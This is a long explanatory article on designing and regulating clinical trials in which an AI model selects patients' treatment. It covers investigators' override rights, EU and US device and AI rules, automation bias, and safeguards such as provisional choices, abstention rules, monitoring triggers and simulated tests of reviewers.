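Randomising clinicians instead of patients, as the depression trial did, reduces the last problem. But a trial has far fewer clinicians than patients, so chance differences between clinicians can affect the result more.

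The method also judges a decision by what would have happened under only one option, such as no chemotherapy. This is a problem when the choice is between two active treatments, SoC1 and SoC2. A patient who would relapse on SoC2 might also relapse on SoC1, yet the method would count SoC1 as the correct choice for her. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that considering both outcomes requires stronger assumptions. A trial can avoid classifying decisions by comparing patients' average outcomes with the recommendation shown and hidden, which measures the benefit of the model as investigators use it.

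Adding a third group with binding assignments would in principle show whether overrides help, but the difference would probably be too small to detect. In the invented trial, good overrides raised the effect from 2.85 to 3.24 points. Detecting that 0.39-point gain would take about 240,000 patients in each of the two groups, or about 19,000 if the trial randomised only discordant patients. Even the larger drop caused by the undiscerning investigators, to 1.86 points, would take about 38,000 patients per group to detect if the trial enrolled everyone.

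## What do trial, device and AI rules require?

No trial or device rule now in force explicitly requires that an investigator be able to override a model. The rules make a doctor responsible for each participant's care, and they often regulate the model as a medical device. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an override, but that part of the act will not apply to device software until August 2028, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers trials. Much of the rest is nonbinding guidance on what agencies expect of sponsors.

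### Who is responsible for medical decisions?

The main international standard for running trials is E6(R3), the guideline on good clinical practice that ICH completed in January 2025. Under it, a qualified physician who is an investigator or sub-investigator should have "overall responsibility for trial-related medical care and decisions". The guideline is not law, but the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors to take account of ICH's guidelines on good clinical practice.

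The regulation itself is binding. Article 49 requires investigators to be medical doctors or members of another profession that the country recognises as qualified for the role. Article 28 makes participants' medical care "the responsibility of an appropriately qualified medical doctor". A model therefore can't be the investigator or take over responsibility for care. But neither article specifies how the doctor should decide, so a doctor who signs off on whatever the model selects seems to satisfy the wording.

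American regulations for both drug and device trials make investigators responsible for protecting "the rights, safety, and welfare" of the participants in their care. The device regulations matter because a trial that tests only a model may use approved drugs in ways that don't require permission for an investigational drug.

The same rules require investigators to follow the protocol. E6(R3) allows them to deviate only where necessary to eliminate an "immediate hazard" to participants, and American regulations have a similar exception that allows changes without the ethics committee's approval. The exception clearly applies if a protocol requires SoC1 for a patient who is severely allergic to it. The woman with the weak heart is a harder case because anthracycline damage tends to build up over several doses, though a doctor could reasonably regard even the first dose as a hazard. No exception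 covers an investigator who merely expects SoC2 to work better.

When a protocol makes the model's choice binding, the general rules leave the investigator much less freedom than Massella and colleagues recommend. They wrote in a personal capacity, not for AIFA, the Italian medicines agency. An investigator gets that wider freedom only if the sponsor writes it into the protocol, in which case choosing SoC2 is no longer a deviation.

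### When European device rules apply

In AIFA's Case Study 2, a model selects each participant's therapy. Dri and colleagues concluded that the agency could not assess the study under Directive 2001/20/EC, the EU's medicines-trial law at the time, because the study's main aim was to test the efficacy of the model, not the safety or efficacy of a medicine. The sponsor of such a study has to contact the medical device authority, which in Italy is the Ministry of Health.

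When a model that isn't under study chooses the background treatment in a trial of a new drug, the sponsor has to deal with device rules as well as medicines-trial rules, because the model counts as decision support software.

The Clinical Trials Regulation has since replaced the directive. It also defines a clinical trial by its aim of investigating medicines, so AIFA's reasoning probably still holds. But many studies aim to investigate both medicines and a biomarker. For example, a trial that randomises patients between SoC1 and SoC2 within each biomarker group produces evidence about the two drugs as well as the biomarker.

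According to Dri and colleagues, software is a medical device if it turns input data into output data, has a medical purpose such as treatment, and is meant to benefit a specific patient. A model that selects a patient's chemotherapy meets all three conditions. Massella and colleagues point out that a tool that only saves staff time in finding people to enrol may not meet them.

A model that analyses gene activity in a tissue sample would normally come under the EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples taken from the body. A study of a test that is not yet on the market counts as interventional if the test results "may influence patient management decisions", and the sponsor needs authorisation before starting it. This applies even if the investigator has the final say, because the model's recommendation can still influence the decision.

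AIFA also advises sponsors to state in the cover letter that the trial involves AI, describe how the AI interacts with the trial, and assess the benefits and risks if it could affect participants. Sponsors should specify the software version, explain how the software handles missing or poor-quality data, and include the relevant information in the consent form. In the guide, AIFA does not ask sponsors to explain what happens when an investigator disagrees with the model.

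### Four criteria in the United States

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
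3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

These criteria are law, but the FDA's interpretation of them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is not binding. The FDA published the revised guidance on 6 January and replaced it with another version on 29 January.

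The first criterion is the hardest for biomarker models to meet. Software fails it by converting a laboratory instrument's signal, such as light or an electrical current produced by a chemical reaction, into a test result. Other software may use the finished result, such as a potassium level in the patient's record, because it is ordinary medical information.

The FDA interprets a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) notes that occasional measurements, such as vital signs taken at separate appointments, generally don't count as a pattern. But the FDA treats genetic sequences as patterns, so software that interprets their clinical relevance fails the test for exemption from device regulation. The agency's examples concern DNA sequences, not gene activity, but software that rescales and interprets activity readings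 from hundreds of genes would be hard to treat differently.

The FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that reads the type of arthritis from a patient's record and lists treatment options in order of priority. The algorithm by Lewis and colleagues also chooses among arthritis treatments, but it would probably count as a device because it uses gene activity in a tissue sample.

Better review can't change this, because the software has to meet all four criteria. If a sponsor showed the investigator both estimates, every gene reading and the validation studies, and gave her a week to decide, the software might meet the fourth criterion but would still fail the first. This makes practical sense, because a doctor can't detect a faulty laboratory measurement by reviewing an estimate based on it. Someone has to check the measurement itself, and device regulation gives the FDA a way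 to require that.

A sponsor might try to separate the test from the software that acts on its result. The FDA describes a similar case in which a doctor enters the result of an authorised lung cancer mutation test and the software identifies approved drugs indicated for use with that test. This software can be exempt, but the test is still a device. The FDA also generally accepts a device's results as medical information only if doctors use the device as its official labelling allows, and a test still under investigation usually has no such labelling.

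The second criterion is also a problem for new biomarkers. The FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the information's relevance to patient care. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), the FDA's presentation on the changes, gives the example of software that estimates heart risk from familiar facts such as smoking history and blood pressure. If the software also uses genomic data with no established relevance, it fails the first two criteria. Sponsors often run a trial because their biomarker's relevance isn't yet established.

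### One recommendation or a list

For the third criterion, the FDA distinguishes options from a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". A list of treatments can meet the criterion, even if it is ranked by priority, but software that names a single treatment does not. PETRUSHKA's ranked list of antidepressants would therefore be more likely to meet it than a screen that shows only "SoC1".

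The 2026 revision relaxed this rule. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) calls the handling of single recommendations the most consequential change to the guidance.

The FDA's rule probably won't help a sponsor whose model chooses between SoC1 and SoC2. Both treatments are accepted for the condition, so more than one option is appropriate for most patients. The agency's examples are somewhat looser than its rule. One is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, even though doctors could often justify more than one. A sponsor might cite that example, but the model would still have to meet the other three criteria.

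For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling the professional what the software is for, what data it needs, how its developers built and validated it, and which patients they tested it on. The output should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data for the individual patient. In one example, software that ranks chemotherapy drugs also shows the warnings and contraindications from each drug's label. Labels for anthracyclines warn of heart damage, so seeing them could prompt the doctor treating the woman with the weak heart to look for her scan.

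The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also cites automation bias, which includes both following incorrect advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Doctors in the standard-care group of ADAPT-Sepsis may have made an error similar to the second by waiting for advice to stop antibiotics.

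This is how the criteria would probably apply to two kinds of software:

| Criterion | Model that reads gene activity and names SoC1 | Software that applies cutoffs to finished procalcitonin results |
|---|---|---|
| No image, test signal or pattern | Fails | Meets it |
| Accepted medical information | Fails if the genes' relevance is not established | Meets it |
| Recommendations, not a directive | Fails, though a ranked list could meet it | Fails if it only says "stop", unless it offers options |
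| Independent review | Depends on what the doctor sees and how urgent the decision is | The same |

The fourth criterion describes a good review in more detail than anything else in these rules, but a developer has to meet it only if they want to keep their software outside device regulation. A gene-activity model is probably a device anyway, so its developer would gain no exemption by following the criterion.

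### Permission to use an unapproved device

If the model is an unapproved device, the sponsor must determine whether the trial needs an investigational device exemption, a permission that Duke's ethics committee wrongly believed its trials did not need. US regulations sort such studies into three groups.

A diagnostic study can be exempt from most of the requirements only if taking the sample does not involve significant risk and doctors do not use the result for diagnosis without confirming it by an established method. There is usually no established method to confirm a prediction of which of two drugs will work better, so a trial that acts on such a prediction will rarely qualify for the exemption.

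Risk separates the other two groups. A study of a significant-risk device needs approval from both the FDA and an ethics committee. This category includes devices that are substantially important in treating disease and could cause serious harm. A study of any other device needs the ethics committee's approval and has to meet a shorter list of requirements on matters such as consent, monitoring and records. The sponsor assesses the risk first and the ethics committee reviews that assessment, but the FDA can overrule both.

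The assessment should consider what happens to a patient if the result is wrong. A false result that leads a woman to go without chemotherapy she needs could shorten her life. A wrong choice between two similar antidepressants may do less harm, especially if the doctor can switch the patient after a few weeks.

Letting the investigator override the model might reduce the risk, but only from errors she can recognise. For a model based on gene activity, the override would therefore be a weak argument that the risk is lower.

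In March 2025, a federal court in Texas struck down an FDA rule that treated tests developed and run within a single laboratory as devices. A sponsor whose laboratory develops and runs its own test now has a stronger argument that device rules don't apply. The argument is weaker for software that a separate company supplies to hospitals.

### What the EU AI Act says about overrides

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", which is the clearest statement about overrides in any of these laws.

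The article still does not give investigators a right to refuse the model's choice. It qualifies its list with "as appropriate and proportionate", and it governs how the provider designs the system. A sponsor could use software with a working override button in a trial whose protocol forbids investigators to use it. Article 26 helps a little by requiring organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An investigator whom the protocol forbids to change the treatment arguably lacks that authority.

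The EU AI Act treats medical device software as high-risk if it is an AI system and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. A test that selects patients for a particular drug would normally need such an assessment. Software that applies a procalcitonin cutoff probably isn't an AI system, because people wrote the whole rule.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists individually, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices and diagnostic tests (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the duties only if its design later changes significantly, so a locked model could remain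 exempt for years.

The rules for devices may change again. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the device laws to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws, which would stop Article 14 from applying to devices directly.

It is also unclear whether the act applies to a model in a trial. It exempts AI systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A separate exemption covers research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. EFPIA, which represents drug companies in Europe, argues that AI used only in developing medicines falls within the research exemption.

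The opposing argument is that a model that chooses a patient's chemotherapy also has a clinical purpose, and that a hospital ward is a real-world setting. This argument seems stronger when a company plans to sell the model than when a sponsor builds it only to choose background treatment in one trial. But even if the exemption doesn't apply, Article 14 might not cover a model that is never marketed, because most high-risk duties begin when a provider puts a system on the market or into service. In that case, device law would be the main protection.

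Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives patients a right to human intervention, but it doesn't give investigators the power to override the model.

### Advice from the medicines agencies

The European Medicines Agency adopted a reflection paper on AI in September 2024. The agency considers it high-risk to use AI to tailor treatment to factors such as a patient's genes and biomarkers. It wants prescribers to have guidance that they can assess critically, and a fallback treatment strategy in case the technology fails. That fallback would help if a sample failed or the software crashed, but it would not help the woman with the weak heart, because her model worked as designed.

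In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on judging whether an AI model is credible enough to support a decision about a drug. The guidance appears to still be a draft, and neither the draft nor a final version would be binding. The sponsor first defines the question the model will help to answer and the model's role in answering it. The sponsor then assesses the risk, based on the model's influence relative to other evidence and the consequences of a wrong decision. The higher the risk, the more evidence the sponsor should provide.

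The FDA gives the example of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. A model predicts which participants are at low risk and can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. The model alone determines who stays, so its influence is high, and a mistake could kill someone.

By the same reasoning, a model has high influence if its choice between two chemotherapy regimens is binding, and less if an investigator also weighs other evidence. A sponsor could therefore argue that a model needs less supporting evidence if investigators can override it. The FDA should accept this argument only if investigators actually review the model's choices, because a model they follow automatically has almost as much influence as one they must obey.

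Hogan Lovells' *FDA's evolving regulatory framework for AI use in drug, device clinical trials* compares the draft with the FDA's advice on an earlier example involving "digital twins", in which a model gave each patient a prognostic score. The FDA suggested using explainable AI to identify the features that contributed most to the score. But explanations did little to help clinicians catch errors in the experiments.

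In January 2026 the two agencies published ten joint principles for using AI in drug development. Under these principles, AI should be human-centric, have a clearly defined role and be in proportion to its risks. The most useful principle here is that sponsors should test the whole system, including how people interact with the AI. A sponsor that reports only a model's accuracy would not meet this principle, because accuracy doesn't show whether investigators catch the model's mistakes. But the principles aren't binding, and they don't establish who should prevail when an investigator and a model disagree.

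### What should an ethics committee ask?

In June 2025 the MRCT Center, a clinical trials research centre at Harvard and Brigham and Women's Hospital, published the *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* with WCG, a company that runs ethics committees. The framework is voluntary and covers only American rules. It starts with seven questions to establish what kind of review a study needs. If the research involves more than minimal risk, as choosing between chemotherapy regimens surely does, the full ethics committee has to review it.

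For AI that is ready for use in a trial, the committee should check that investigators will review outputs "promptly before they influence clinical or research decision-making". This would rule out letting software place an order for SoC1 before anyone has looked at the output, because the output would already have influenced the patient's care. An email that states the treatment but withholds the score lets the investigator see the output in time, but gives her little to review.

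Other questions in the framework also bear on treatment selection:

- Will the AI act autonomously, or does a person have to decide before anything changes?
- How might the output influence a health professional's decisions?
- What safeguards keep human judgement in critical decisions?
- What training will the people who use the output receive?
- Is the model locked, and if not, which changes would require another review?

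The MRCT Center also wants "criteria for intervening in AI outputs", to prevent over-reliance and loss of skill. Such criteria would be close to an override rule, but the committee would still have to ask whether an investigator may give the other treatment and how doing so would affect the patient's place in the trial. The framework explicitly mentions overriding AI only in a separate checklist for administrative uses, such as recruitment. Its omission for treatment selection is probably an oversight.

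The MRCT Center acknowledges that committees may not get complete information about a proprietary algorithm, and advises them to consult experts on questions they can't judge themselves. If a committee can't find out how a model was validated, it can still ask what the investigator will see and what she may do in response, since the sponsor decides both.

An ethics committee can insist that a protocol allow overrides even if no law requires it. In the United States, the committee can require changes to a protocol before approving it, and European countries can attach conditions to a trial's authorisation. If the approved protocol lets an investigator choose SoC2 because of a heart scan, she doesn't have to argue that SoC1 is an immediate hazard.

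## Which design choices make review effective?

A protocol that permits overrides helps the woman with the weak heart only if her investigator sees the scan, can compare the two regimens, and can choose SoC2 without her losing her place in the trial. The sponsor decides most of this when it writes the protocol, but public trial records often leave it out. *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials* (2026) describes records that mention AI but give little or no detail about its methods, the order of the steps or human oversight. One record doesn't show whether a health professional checked the system's letters before they were sent. The researchers deliberately included records that were hard to classify, so their sample can't show how common such gaps are.

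### Before the model runs

The laboratory first checks that the woman's tumour sample has enough material and that control samples with known values give the right readings. The software then lists every value the model needs and stops if one is missing. These checks catch errors that an investigator can't see in a finished estimate, such as readings on the wrong scale.

Poor inputs can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with the same AI-assisted device. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. These figures are rough because, with five patients, each mistake lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points. Strict input checks also have a drawback, since a failed sample can mean another biopsy or a delay.

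The protocol should also apply known contraindications as fixed rules before the model runs, so that the model can't select a contraindicated treatment. For example, a rule could exclude SoC1 if a scan shows heart function below a set cutoff. An ethics committee can read and check such a rule. But this woman's heart function is only mildly reduced and falls above the cutoff. A second, higher cutoff could trigger a warning that shows the investigator her scan without ruling out any treatment. The sponsor has to set this second cutoff carefully, because investigators who see warnings for half their patients may stop reading them.

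### Recording a provisional choice

Before seeing the model's result, the investigator records which regimen she would choose and why. For example, she enters SoC2 and cites the patient's heart scan. If the model then selects SoC1, the trial has a documented case in which the two choices differed, which a count of overrides can't provide.

A provisional choice might also make the reviewer less likely to accept a bad recommendation. The idea comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people before they accept an answer too quickly. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 members of the public pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click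 to request the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

When the AI was wrong, participants found the right ingredient 8% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, 27% with the forcing designs, and 49% without any AI. Forcing made up less than half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference, and people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that protected them best. The three forcing designs performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the AI's suggestion is better than simply waiting for it.

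Later tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 American doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after writing down their own answers to diagnostic cases. Those who answered first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

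Everett and colleagues didn't plant any errors, and their AI alone scored at least as well as either group of doctors. Their trial therefore shows what doctors may lose by deciding before they see good advice, but not how well deciding first protects them from bad advice. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, which wasn't a significant difference. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot, and its supposedly independent analysis seemed to lean towards those answers. A clinical trial that uses a model to select treatment should therefore keep the doctor's provisional choice out of the model's inputs.

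*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment closest to a choice between SoC1 and SoC2. In it, 32 physicians chose between two unnamed treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They based their first choice on a simulated trial, which always favoured the same treatment. They then saw a model's estimates for the individual patient and could change their choice.

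In six of the cases, the model predicted that the favoured treatment would not improve survival. In five of those six, between 56% and 88% of the physicians switched after seeing the estimates, before learning anything about how the model was trained or validated. Switching may have been reasonable, since the cases had no agreed right answers. The participants were also fairly junior, and only three were fully trained specialists. Still, committing to a choice didn't make these physicians stick to it. A provisional choice is useful mainly because it creates a record, and it has not been shown to improve the investigator's judgement.

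### Showing estimates and knowing when to abstain

The woman's investigator should see 72% for SoC1 and 64% for SoC2, with the uncertainty in each, and not just "SoC1". In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased model swayed both groups, but descriptive flags did not. A less directive output would probably reduce the influence of good advice as well as bad. It also doesn't guarantee independent judgment. Hussain and colleagues showed their physicians estimates without a recommendation, and most still switched in several cases.

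The heart scan should appear next to the estimates, because an investigator who has to request it from another hospital is less likely to check it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

The uncertainty in the estimates for the two regimens may be larger than the difference between them. Suppose the developers had data from 70 patients on each regimen, about as many as the arthritis models were trained on. If 72% of one group and 64% of the other had responded, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −7 to 23 percentage points. Predictions for one patient from many genes are usually less certain than group averages. An accurate screen would therefore state that the predictions are too uncertain to show which regimen is better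 for the patient.

When two treatments have nearly the same predicted success rate, the model should abstain, naming no treatment and leaving the choice to the investigator. The protocol has to specify the rule in advance, for example that the model abstains when the gap is less than five percentage points. Abstaining on near-ties does patients little harm. Suppose a third of patients have gaps that small, averaging 2.5 points. Even if investigators picked the lower-scoring treatment for all of them, the overall success rate would fall by only about 0.8 points. If a reasonable rule makes the model abstain for most patients, the model isn't ready to choose treatment.

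The model should also abstain when a patient is unlike the people in its training data, because a warning may not be enough. In one of the myeloma cases, 23 of the 32 physicians switched treatment after seeing the model's estimates. When they then learned that the model had not been trained on any similar patients, they reported less confidence, but only three changed their choice again. The simulated trial didn't apply to that patient either, so they had no clearly better guide. Buçinca and colleagues also tested a version that displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure, and participants did no better than with an explanation alone.

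Letting the model abstain on unusual patients would not automatically protect the woman with the weak heart. Her gene readings are ordinary and the model has no field for heart function, so her inputs would resemble the training data. The software could flag her only if the developers had recorded the training patients' heart function and the trial's entry form included hers.

### Overrides, reasons and a second opinion

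The investigator decides to keep SoC2. Under a well-designed protocol this isn't a deviation, and the patient keeps her place in the trial, her follow-up and her access to the new drug. If overriding the model meant extra paperwork for the hospital or the loss of the new drug for the patient, the investigator would have a reason unrelated to the patient's heart to accept SoC1.

She records her reason from a short list:

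- a contraindication or drug interaction
- a recent change in the patient's condition
- an earlier treatment that suggests one regimen won't work
- doubt about the sample or the data
- the patient's preference
- another reason, which she has to explain in writing

The list separates the patient's wishes from the doctor's judgement, which many of the trials of biomarker advice did not do. But even slightly more effort can discourage overrides, as it did among the simulated clinicians in *SimClinician* (2025), though they are weak evidence about real ones. A sponsor can avoid the problem by requiring a reason in every discordant case, even when the investigator accepts the model's choice, so that neither decision is quicker.

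The reasons for accepting a model's output are also informative. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes radiology residents who recorded why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing an AI's output. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. With a gene-based model, an investigator who switches to SoC1 will usually have to give the second reason, because she can't see what the genes show. That is acceptable if the model has been well validated and she has checked the patient's record and found no reason against the switch.

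A discordant case can go to a second clinician or a tumour board. The reviewer should choose a regimen before learning what the investigator chose. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from an AI as one from a human. The study had only four second readers, but the result suggests that doctors may be reluctant to contradict a colleague.

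A second oncologist who sees the heart scan would probably choose SoC2 as well. But if 400 patients are in the model's arm and 30% of cases are discordant, a second oncologist would have to review 120 cases. The trial could skip this review when the reason for the disagreement is a clear contraindication. It also needs a deadline after which the investigator's choice stands, so that review doesn't delay chemotherapy.

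### Deliberately bad models in a trial's X-ray readings

Researchers at Novartis tested a similar arrangement, in which disagreement between a person and a model brings in a second person. Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), in *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, used X-rays from two completed trials of secukinumab, a drug for inflammatory disease of the spine. Radiologists had scored the damage at 24 points on each patient's spine, from 0 to 3. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues compared three ways of producing the final score:

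- Two radiologists read every patient's X-rays.
- The model replaces the second radiologist, and its score counts towards the result.
- The model's score is only compared with the first radiologist's. If they disagree, a second radiologist reads the X-rays, and only the human scores count.

The trained model was mediocre, with a balanced accuracy of 65%, but all three methods still gave an average damage score of about 10 in the first trial. Chen and colleagues then replaced it with a model that guessed at random. The average rose to 18.9 when the random model's score counted toward the result, but stayed close to the radiologists' own when the model only prompted a second reading. The trained model had reduced the share of patients who needed a second radiologist from 100% to 60%. With the random model, that reduction disappeared because its scores differed so often from the radiologists'.

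Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Neither trial had found a significant difference in spinal damage between its arms, so every method could easily reach the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues also tried a model that scored every point as 0, which caused little distortion because about 80% of the points were 0. When a radiologist misses damage, such a model's score will match the radiologist's, so there will be no second reading.

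The result applies only partly to treatment choice. A bad model that chooses between SoC1 and SoC2 would also disagree with investigators often, and reviewing those disagreements could reveal the problem. But a trial that discards a model's X-ray score loses only some savings. A model that selects treatment helps patients only if its choice sometimes replaces the investigator's, so the trial can't use it only to prompt human review.

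A second radiologist can look at the same X-ray and see the damage, but a patient's record doesn't show a second oncologist which regimen her tumour will respond to. Chen and colleagues used completed trials, in which radiologists read the X-rays without seeing the model's score, so their simulation leaves out automation bias, the main threat to an investigator's review.

### When no result arrives

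The protocol needs a fallback for missing results. If the laboratory's network fails and the woman has no result on the day her chemotherapy should start, she gets SoC2, the provisional choice her investigator has already recorded. In the X-ray simulation, a missing model score automatically counted as a disagreement and brought in a second human reader. A trial could likewise ask a second clinician to confirm the investigator's choice if time allows.

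When there is no result to display, the screen should show that and give the reason. *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time* (2020) describes a trial of an AI that flags bleeding in the brain on scans. A missing flag could mean that the AI had found nothing, that the trial had hidden its finding, or that the scan had never reached the system. The designers wanted this ambiguity so that radiologists couldn't tell which scans were in the comparison group. When a model selects treatment, the same ambiguity could leave an investigator waiting for advice that isn't coming, as may have happened in ADAPT-Sepsis.

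### Monitoring the model and its reviewers

Locking the model means fixing everything that affects its output, including the abstention margin, the list of contraindications and the rules for missing values. For each patient, the log should contain the version, the inputs, both estimates, the provisional and final choices, the reason, and when someone opened the result. Massella and colleagues also want an audit trail of any changes to the data and a plan, made in advance, for checking the model's accuracy over time. Rerunning stored cases every month is an easy way to check that the model hasn't changed, because a locked model must give exactly the same outputs.

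Locking a model leaves known flaws in place until the sponsor amends the protocol. The MRCT Center suggests agreeing beforehand on what would prompt another ethics review or a return to an earlier version that performed acceptably.

An independent monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who can see the results while the trial is running, is well placed to review the discordant cases. Each investigator sees only a few of them, and the sponsor may want the model to succeed. The committee can set triggers in advance. While the model is paused, patients get the investigator's provisional choice. The thresholds here are invented:

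| What the committee sees | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A stored case gives a different output when rerun | Someone has changed the software | Pause the model |
| 25 discordant cases among the first 50 patients, when 15 were expected | Reversed labels, a faulty assay or unusual patients | Pause the model and check the samples and code |
| No overrides in 60 discordant cases | Investigators aren't reading the outputs, or the model has persuaded them | Check the logs and test the reviewers |
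| Twice as many abstentions as expected | Patients differ from those in the training data | Review recruitment and the laboratory's readings |
| Several overrides for the same heart problem | The contraindication rule is too narrow | Consider amending the rule |

The second trigger could catch the kind of error that doctors at Duke had no way of noticing. If investigators normally disagree with the model about 30% of patients, an error that reverses all its choices would raise the figure to 70%. At the normal rate, 25 or more disagreements in 50 patients would occur by chance in only about one trial in 400. With reversed choices, almost every trial would reach that number. The sponsor can forecast the normal rate by running the model on past patients. If the labels were already reversed at that point, the model would disagree with doctors about most of those patients, which should raise concern.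 The check is less sensitive if only one drug's labels are reversed, and useless if the normal rate is close to 50%.

The third trigger depends on how likely it is to see no overrides in 60 discordant cases. If investigators overrode the model in 5% of such cases, that chance would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so seeing none puts the true rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. In the depression trial, clinicians and patients departed from the recommendation in roughly 28% of disagreements. A rate below 5% should therefore prompt a check that investigators are reading the outputs, although they might have good reasons for deferring to a well-validated model. The log records whether they opened the estimates, and for how long.

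By the same calculation, a hospital with three discordant cases and no overrides could still have a true override rate as high as 63%. The committee can learn little about one hospital from so few cases, so it has to pool data across hospitals or find another way to test individual reviewers.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A log can record that an investigator opened a result, but not whether she would have noticed a mistake in it. To test this, the sponsor can give investigators simulated patients and plant errors in some of the recommendations, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends such simulations for training. The sponsor should never plant errors in real care, because a patient would get the wrong treatment whenever an investigator missed one.

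The woman with the weak heart would make a good test case, with the model recommending SoC1 and the scan included in her record. Most of the other recommendations in the test should be sound, so that it also measures how often investigators reject good advice.

When judging whether review works, investigators' actions matter more than the trust they report. In the pilot study *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less than the correct ones.

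If 40 investigators each review 12 cases, two of which contain a planted error, and they catch 50 of the 80 errors, the detection rate is 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 73%. The true interval is probably somewhat wider because each investigator's answers are related. The physicians in the myeloma experiment took 30 to 45 minutes to assess 12 patients, so the test would take each investigator less than an hour. Writing the cases takes longer, though *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* suggests that language models can produce realistic ones with little effort. Its own synthetic cases went through a consensus review first.

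Like the published experiments, such a test probably overstates how well investigators would do in the trial, and it covers only errors that a reader could find in the patient's record. To test for other errors, the sponsor can send the laboratory disguised control samples and compare the results with the known values.

### Three complete arrangements

All three arrangements can use the same input checks, provisional choice, log and monitoring. They differ in what the investigator may do when she disagrees with the model.

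| Arrangement | What happens to the woman with the weak heart | Trial it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | Her investigator prescribes SoC2 and records why | A trial of a new drug in which the model only sets the background treatment, or a trial of how the model performs in ordinary use | If the model shows no benefit, investigators may simply have ignored it |
| Override on listed grounds | Her investigator prescribes SoC2 because heart risk is on the list | A biomarker-strategy trial that tests the model's choices | Someone has to rule on borderline reasons |
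| Binding assignment with a safety exit | She gets SoC2 only if her heart risk meets the exit's definition of serious | A trial of a simple, fixed cutoff, when experts accept either treatment for everyone enrolled | Investigators can't act on lesser concerns, and may keep some patients out of the trial |

With listed grounds, a second clinician can judge whether an unforeseen problem belongs in the open category.

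Binding assignments make most sense in trials that aim to show similar outcomes, as OPTIMA did, because overrides can hide a real difference. The safety exit should let the patient switch to the other treatment and stay in the trial, without the investigator having to persuade the sponsor first. A sponsor that can't define an exit that covers patients like this woman should choose one of the other arrangements. A new model that combines hundreds of genes is a poor candidate for binding assignments, because investigators can't check its reasoning and there may be little evidence that its choices help patients.

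The woman's trial tests a new drug, and the model only selects the background chemotherapy, so the protocol should allow unrestricted overrides. It should require the regimen to be named before randomisation but allow changes if her heart gets worse.
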